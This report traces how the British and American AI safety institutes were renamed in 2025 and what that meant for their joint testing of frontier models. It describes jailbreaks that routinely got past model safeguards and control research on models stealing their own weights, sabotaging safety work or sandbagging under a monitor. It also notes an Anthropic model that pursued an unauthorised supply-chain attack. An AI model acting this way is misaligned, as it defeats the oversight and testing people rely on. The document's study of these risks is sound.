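# The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes and its effect on international AI testing

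## How the institutes worked and tested together before 2025

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies what the most capable AI models can do, what harm they might cause and how well their safeguards work. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023. The British body (the UK institute, for short) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still goes by AISI. The American body (the US center) was the US AI Safety Institute, or US AISI, until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It changed its name again in autumn 2026. To understand what the renamings changed, readers need to know what the two bodies did before them and whose permission they depended on.

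### Two offices without powers of compulsion

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 was the occasion for creating both institutes. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave three reasons for a state tester. AI companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests needed secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that only governments hold. Governments also needed to understand the technology better before they could write sensible rules for it. The British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

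The UK institute took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 with £100 million, and it sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government planned to test whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, how they affect society (including through bias and manipulation), whether attackers could break their safeguards, and whether a model might escape human control by deceiving its operators or copying itself. It defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, and AI security much more narrowly as the protection of AI systems from attack. Both were in the institute's scope. In the later arguments over names, "security" usually has a wider sense that includes deliberate misuse and threats to the state, much of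 which the British plans of 2023 already covered.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tied the new institute to an executive order that President Biden had signed earlier that week. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement science and technical standards. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, give researchers places to test them, and work with similar bodies in allied countries, starting with Britain's.

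Neither body could compel a company to hand over a model. The British government wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would not call any system safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. The institute's access depended on a pledge by the leading companies to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, which the government would seek to extend to the institute. A year later, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its technology chief, Leung, reported only that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. The US center had no statute behind it either, and a president could revoke the executive order it relied on.

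The commitments that governments and companies had accepted at Bletchley were looser still. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit's session on testing, lists ten countries and the European Union alongside companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release. Governments acknowledged a growing role in seeing that models developed in their own countries received outside evaluations, under their own laws. They would plan to share results with other countries where a model was to be deployed, but only "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Most of the leading developers were American, so Britain's role in testing before release depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and, less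 visibly, of the American government.

### How a pre-release test works

Developers had no legal duty to let government testers examine a model before its release, so each test required the developer's agreement. UK AISI, which then had about two dozen researchers, explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it lacked the capacity to test every model. It selected models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. In practice, it chose frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

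Testers then get access to the model for a limited period. They can work through the developer's programming interface, sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, without holding the model's files. The depth of access makes a great difference to what they can find. If all the model's filters are on, a tester may see refusals where a determined user with months to spare would get answers. Some developers have let outside testers turn the filters down. To draw out the most a model can do, testers may also want to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task, or connect it to software tools. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that the institute's staff had a long way to go before they could claim to be near that maximum.

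The evaluations take several forms. Automated question sets are quick and cover many subjects, and another AI model often grades the answers. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps on its own. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden string of text. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand or try to get around its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the AI's help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

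These methods take very different amounts of time and effort, and there is little time for testing before a model's release. In 2024 the UK institute therefore piloted a three-tier scheme. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and give low confidence. If they show a worrying gain in ability, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model. A large jump leads to full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, which can take several weeks. The institute itself pointed out that if a light test misses a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the heavier ones.

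The testers then reported to the developer, ideally before launch, so that the company could still fix a safeguard. The UK institute did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and the company decided whether to release the model. Ilott and Leung insisted that the tests were not "government safety certificates".

The UK institute published only a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material. It kept its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the test. Sharing results with another government requires separate conditions, and Britain and the United States agreed on theirs in the spring of 2024.

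### The agreements of 2024

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK Government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, with common methods and infrastructure, and to do research together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would share information across all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a developer's agreement with one institute could restrict what that institute told the other. The summary did not include joint work on unreleased models, but the institutes soon began doing it.

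The UK institute was the first of the two to start testing, and by the spring of 2024 it had already tested one frontier model before its release. In June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that the institute had also tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US center. Information went from the UK to the US at that point because the US center had not yet announced its own access agreements.

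On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Neither memorandum was legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

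### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Staff of both institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. On 19 November they published an overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The two teams ran separate tests and compared notes on method and interpretation. They covered four domains: biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Staff tried their tests on a practice set of tasks, read the results by hand, and corrected prompts and software that had held the model back before running the full set.

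Many of the tests ran in a loop. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action. The software carried out the action in a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. In the hacking challenges, the model had ten attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded.

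| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US center | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level | UK institute | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK institute | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US center | 57% | 48% |
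| Software engineering | UK institute | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK institute | 47% | 35% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. The upgraded model solved 13 of the 40 public challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. At apprentice level, meaning the skills of someone with one to three years in the profession, the upgraded model led by five tasks to four. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The larger gaps, in general reasoning and machine learning, are better evidence that the upgrade made the model more capable.

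The US institute published its biology findings, but the UK institute withheld its own. The US institute gave the model multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work and compared its scores with those of PhD-level scientists. The model scored well below the experts on laboratory protocols, planning DNA cloning and reading figures, and matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only with programming tools, and its score dropped sharply without them. That result is the best argument in the report for testing models with the tools that real users have.

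The US center tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them got past the safeguards. The UK institute also tried its own attacks and found that it could routinely get around the safeguards. Both said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

The institutes warned against reading their findings as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They noted that the testing period was short, so users would probably find tricks that the testers had missed. The testers had tuned their set-up for the Claude models, which made the comparison with OpenAI's models uneven. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the model might have scored higher with a bigger budget.

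These figures are now out of date. By December 2025, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In spring 2026 UK AISI described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The procedure from the 2024 test has lasted, with two governments examining the same unreleased model and each running tests the other lacked.

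The two institutes ran another joint test within weeks, on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the model solved 45 percent of the 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. Its successes included three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. It scored 36 percent on the British apprentice-level tasks, against 46 percent for the best comparison model. On the other tests it mostly performed about as well as the comparison models. The early version that the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they had to build workarounds before they could measure its other abilities.

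The o1 test also shows that scores are hard to compare between reports. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57 percent on the American machine-learning tasks in November. In December it was one of the comparison models for o1, and the best of those averaged 49 percent on a collection of tasks that NIST described in the same words. The test set-up had probably changed.

Ilott and Leung counted 16 models that the UK institute had evaluated in its first year, including publicly available ones, and several joint exercises with the American institute. Few of these tests led to a published report as detailed as the one on Claude.

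### From two institutes to a network

Other governments were meanwhile setting up their own institutes, and at a second summit, in Seoul, leaders agreed to connect them. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dated 21 May, has the same eleven signatories as the Bletchley testing statement: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same day, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that she would convene the institutes near San Francisco later that year.

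The meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which was renamed in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed. The US center was the Network's first chair.

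The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of common work in their mission statement: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. They planned to work toward common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of domestic results "as appropriate". No member took on a duty to test a particular model or to share its results with the others. The Network was a forum for discussing methods, and access to unreleased models remained a matter between each institute and each company.

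In its fact sheet on the launch, NIST also announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US institute would lead, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. It would cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. The US institute was therefore already working on security before the government removed "safety" from its name.

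For its first joint exercise, the Network avoided the problem of access by testing an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could run without asking because Meta had published its parameters. Teams from the US center, the UK institute and the Singapore institute used three public benchmarks, or standard question sets, and met weekly through October and November 2024. They wanted to learn whether three governments giving the same test to the same model would get the same results.

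*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a paper by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the British, American and Singaporean teams at first got scores more than five percentage points apart on a set of grade-school math problems, even though all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, compared with 94.8 for the British team and 96.4 for the American team.

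Scores differed more on a reading comprehension test that included some unanswerable questions. Out of 100, the American team got 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and the British 73.3. The gap came from differences in effort rather than an error. The Americans had worked more on their instructions and let the model reason before answering, while the other two teams had used basic prompts. In a test about weapons, the same gap could have decided whether a government saw cause for alarm.

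The third benchmark, which the US center ran alone, covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The center had given it worked examples only in English, and the members concluded that native speakers from other countries could make such tests fairer. They planned a broader joint exercise for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

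## Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025

The AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By the end of that week the British government had declined to sign the summit's declaration, signed an agreement with Anthropic and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers promised that the institute's work would stay the same, while critics accused them of abandoning much of what Britain had set out to do in 2023. In its later research the institute kept working on loss of control, as ministers had promised, but its record on bias supports the critics.

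### The Paris summit

The American vice president, JD Vance, announced a change of priorities at the summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard and that the United States would be the preferred partner of other countries. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he warned foreign governments against tightening their rules for American technology companies. He wanted AI to stay free of "ideological bias" and not be used for censorship, and he expected it to create jobs. However, The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quotes him as denying that all safety concerns "go out the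 window".

According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the Americans had objected to the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". The British government instead said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the threat AI poses to national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter that July, and pointed out that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

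Few outsiders found the explanation convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility as a leader in safe AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with the United States.

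Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The suspicion was natural, since President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* concedes that American influence is an "undeniably convenient" explanation but looks for the causes at home. It adds that the government later reinforced the change of direction by announcing an indefinite delay to its AI bill. The two explanations are compatible, and the renaming fits both. The government renamed the institute three days after the summit and disowned subjects that Vance had complained about, but it also presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth.

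### What Kyle announced

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The government issued a press release the same day. On 24 February Kyle sent a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee. The announcement, press release, statement and letter are worded differently, and much of the later disagreement arose because people had read different ones.

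Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, so security would help growth. The new name, he said, brought the institute into line with what most people would expect it to do. He announced three additions:

- A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that AI makes easier, including the production of child sexual abuse images.
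- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess what frontier models can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses.
- The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". It would keep the results from the public but share them with allies.

These changes were smaller than they sounded. The institute's founding plan already covered openly released models, and in October 2024 UK AISI reported that its societal impacts team had begun to consider criminal misuse. The announcement gave that work its own team and a partner, the government department responsible for the police. Working with the defence laboratory brought the institute closer to the military, which became one of the main objections to the change.

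The UK government was less consistent about what the institute would not do. It wrote in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle (2025) used nearly the same words to Onwurah. In Munich, however, he used the present tense, saying that the staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not politicians. He went further in his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), where he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". "Will not" suggests that the government had made a decision, but if the priorities had always been the same, there was nothing to decide. The institute's own publications show that Kyle's "always" is wrong about bias.

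Freedom of speech, by contrast, had never been one of the institute's declared subjects. The closest subject in the 2023 plan was large-scale disinformation. A British minister had little reason to rule out work on freedom of speech unless someone had accused the institute of policing opinion, and Vance had accused European regulators of that three days before. None of the four texts mentions Vance, so his influence is only a guess.

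"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release, though in the same sentence he promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. Yet the press release listed only harms that people might do with AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It did not mention loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, although this had been one of the institute's four original priorities for testing.

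Kyle's own texts did mention the risk of losing control of AI. He told the Munich audience that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". In both the statement and the letter he cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on dangers that might come "from the models themselves". Anyone who saw only the press release could reasonably conclude that the government had lost interest in the problem. The Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute no longer appeared to be working on AI "running amok". It first went online at 00:01 London time on the day of the speech, before Kyle had spoken.

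None of the four texts mentions the plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung had called a critical step three months earlier toward giving it the power and independence it needed. Kyle assured the conference that testing was neither a barrier to market access nor a "blocker to innovation". The renamed institute depended on companies' goodwill as much as before.

### The agreement with Anthropic

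The press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it the day before. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI tools could improve people's access to government information and services. They also planned to look at uses of AI in science, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups. The government would draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses data on real conversations with Claude to track how people use AI at work. Under the clause on testing, the department and Anthropic would continue their research with the institute into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum was voluntary and not legally binding, and it left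 future purchasing decisions open.

Meyer covered the two announcements as one story, and the government had encouraged this by putting them in one press release. They were also connected in substance, because DSIT, the institute's parent department, now wanted Anthropic's help with public services. The institute needed Anthropic's permission to test Claude before release, and part of its job was to find Claude's faults. Kyle was the minister responsible for both relationships. The institute might therefore hesitate to publish unfavourable findings, or Kyle might prefer that it hold them back.

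The government's commercial ties with AI companies grew. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for job seekers. In July 2025 Kyle signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI (2025). The institute also made its own research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning toward the use of frontier AI in defence and national security (Khlaaf 2025). She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that Britain's institute might investigate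 these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf did not mention the Anthropic agreement, but the institute did not meet this condition, because it depended on companies to give it access voluntarily.

The institute's published work gives little sign of the clean bill of health that she feared. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that UK AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its *Updates on AISI's work* also lists an October 2026 investigation into why an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. This is only partly reassuring, because the institute decides what to publish and keeps much of its work secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether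 it has ever softened or withheld a finding to protect a partnership.

### The research before and after

Birtwistle, whom Fortune also interviewed, saw the renaming as a retreat. He said that "a whole range of harms to people and society" might go unaddressed, although the government had promised to deal with them through the institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the change a significant shift in mission toward countering cyber threats. Kyle and Hogarth maintained that the old name had described the work badly. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, and the institute's own lists of research topics are a better guide to its work.

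The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. It divides the study of risks into six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other teams work on remedies for these risks.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Priority for testing from 2023 | Two of the six risk areas |
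| Other crime | One concern of the societal impacts team by October 2024 | A risk area with its own team |
| Loss of control | Priority for testing from 2023 | A risk area, plus a team working on control methods |
| Alignment | Not a separate priority for testing | Its own team and an international grant programme |
| Safeguards | Priority for testing from 2023 | Its own team |
| Manipulation and other social effects | Priority for testing from 2023 | Two risk areas, human influence and societal resilience |
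| Bias and discrimination | Named in the 2023 plan, no longer named by October 2024 | Not one of the risk areas |

UK AISI continued to work on loss of control after the renaming. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech, it was advertising for alignment and control researchers to work on the risk that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems. Alignment research looks for ways to build AI systems that do not try to cause harm. Control research looks for ways to stop a system from doing damage if alignment fails, for instance by having a second model monitor it or by limiting what it can access. The institute's alignment team wrote on the forum LessWrong that no known technical remedy would be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

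For the control work described in the agenda, researchers had built copies of the computing environments in which AI companies use their own models. They used these to test whether a model might steal its own parameters or sabotage safety research without a monitor noticing. They also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. This is AI safety research as the term was used in 2023, and it has little to do with criminals or hostile states, although it now comes under a security heading.

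In the summer of 2025 the institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) reports that the fund offered more than £15 million, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, to researchers anywhere in the world. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had raised the total to £27 million and chosen the first 60 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* states the aim as reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Some of the money came from other funders, so the total overstates what the British government spent. Even so, the fund is the strongest evidence against Meyer's report that the institute seemed to have dropped the subject.

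The Trends Report has a chapter on loss of control. One set of tests covered simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing a financial service's identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The institute cautioned that real conditions would be much harder. Its staff also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was failing on purpose without being told to. They found none, but said the monitor might have missed some.

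The new criminal misuse team first tested whether models would help with crimes. Staff wrote questions, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors, and put reworded versions to a range of models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. The team acknowledged that the test covered only single written exchanges and measured models' willingness to help, not how useful their help would be to a criminal. It planned human uplift studies next. By 2026 the institute had also published a method for measuring how much models could help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

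The institute's work also contradicts Meyer's other claim, that it had stopped watching societal risks. The agenda added societal resilience as an activity for 2025, covering dangers such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption and the failure of AI systems in critical infrastructure. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety, from a programme that it had opened to applications before the renaming.

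The Trends Report followed with a chapter on social effects. Researchers had people discuss political questions with AI models and measured how far the participants' opinions moved. Larger models persuaded more people, but extra training in persuasion had a greater effect than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. In another survey, of nearly 2,500 voters, 32 percent of chatbot users had consulted one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. A related experiment found that a chatbot and an ordinary internet search had almost the same effect on people's belief in misinformation. The institute was therefore still studying misinformation after the renaming,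 although the subject is close to the questions of freedom of speech that Kyle had ruled out.

Bias is the one subject in the table that the institute gave up. When the institute launched in November 2023, ministers promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it would explore all risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of control. For a study of bias that UK AISI described in February 2024, its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, in the role of a friend, to recommend careers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent. When the parents were less well off, it suggested diplomat 13 percent of the time and historian 74 percent. The institute chose careers because the advice could affect what a real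 person later earned.

The institute began retreating from this work well before Kyle's speech. In the same February 2024 document, under the Conservative government that had founded it, the institute said it would concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI shapes what people believe. Its list of priorities that October, under Labour, still included social effects, but it gave manipulation and bad advice as the examples and did not mention discrimination. Kyle was therefore describing the institute more or less as it stood in early 2025, and was wrong only in saying that it had always been that way. His announcement added a public commitment that the institute would not return to the earlier work.

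Fortune had asked the government who would monitor bias in AI now that the institute would not, and had received no reply by the time it published. Birtwistle wondered whether there was still a plan. Kyle answered ten days later, in the statement and the letter. He wrote that his department dealt with these matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Both concern the people who build or buy particular applications. He did not name a body that would check new frontier models for discrimination before their release.

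## The American reorganization of 2025

Britain renamed its institute within days of the Paris summit, but the American government did not decide what to do with its own until June. For some weeks the US AI Safety Institute, as it was still called, seemed likely to lose nearly all its staff. It kept most of its testing work and gained new duties, including assessing Chinese models and opposing foreign regulation.

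### From the repeal to the new name

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The repeal ended that requirement but did not close the US center. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the center's legal foundation was separate from the order, but it could not tell whether the center would continue. The center still had its voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

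Three days later Trump signed his own order, which called for an AI action plan and for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The phrase soon reached the center's outside partners.

Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left on 5 February. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she had held the post for a year and negotiated the agreements with the two companies. The American delegation to Paris the following week included nobody from the center.

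On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the center as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) more cautiously put the number at up to roughly 500, and reported that some employees had received verbal notice but officials had not settled how far the cuts would go. The administration was targeting probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two in a job and are easier to fire. Almost everyone at the center was probationary because the office was barely a year old. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) conceded that nobody could yet say whether the administration objected to the center's subject or had simply picked the staff who were easiest to remove.

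The mass firing at the center reported in February did not happen, although the reports were probably right about what NIST was preparing. Fortune's Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, had written that the center seemed "effectively done for". *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said the threat had passed by 6 March. The government's personnel office had meanwhile revised its memo on probationary staff to make clear that it was not directing agencies to fire them.

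The center did change what it asked of its research partners, a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that worked with it under cooperative research agreements. In early March NIST sent them a revised agreement, according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. The old version had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behavior in models. The revision dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

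Wired broke this story, and much of the later commentary depends on it, including *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which called the change short-sighted. Better corroboration comes from *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025), an April article for the regulatory news service MLex, which reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. In Britain, Kyle had told Parliament that his institute would not work on bias. The American government kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning from discrimination against groups of people to political slant.

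At least some of the consortium's work then lapsed. When NIST later relaunched the consortium, it announced that it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

### Lutnick's statement

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the US center badly, since it never had the power to regulate or censor. CIO Dive, a trade publication, asked the department how the new body would differ from the old one and got no immediate answer.

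The idea of dropping "safety" from the name predated the Trump administration's plans. In 2024 the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a similar center, according to its report *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce legislation to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Some members of both parties had therefore already wanted to keep a government testing body under another name.

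Lutnick's list of duties mixes old work and new. The table sets each one beside what the center had done before.

| Duty in the June 2025 statement | The center's earlier work | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's main government contact for testing and research | Dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI under the 2024 agreements | Old work, new status |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | The same agreements | Old |
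| Unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Tests of cyber and biological abilities; a taskforce that also covered chemical weapons | Old |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards, with the rest of NIST | Part of the founding mission | Old, now centered on security |
| Shared evaluation methods with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | The TRAINS taskforce of November 2024 | Old |
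| Assessment of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Published comparisons of American models | New |
| Search for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | None published | New |
| Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | None | New |
| American "dominance" of international AI standards | Common testing methods with allied institutes | New aim |

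As industry's main point of contact, the center had a claim on the companies' attention that other agencies lacked, but it had no power over them. It remained part of NIST, which was short of permanent leaders. NIST (2025) presented the change to its advisory committee a week later, when it had an acting director, and slides for the same meeting list acting heads for its finance, legal and standards coordination offices.

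Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" is the most important word in his account of the center's old duties. Testers can already demonstrate that a model helps with hacking, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a later model might deceive its developers or escape their control. In 2024 the center had also measured how well models could improve other machine-learning models, an ability that affects how fast AI might develop beyond human supervision. Lutnick did not mention it. He listed only examples, so he ruled nothing out, but a cautious manager could read the list as a reason to avoid such subjects.

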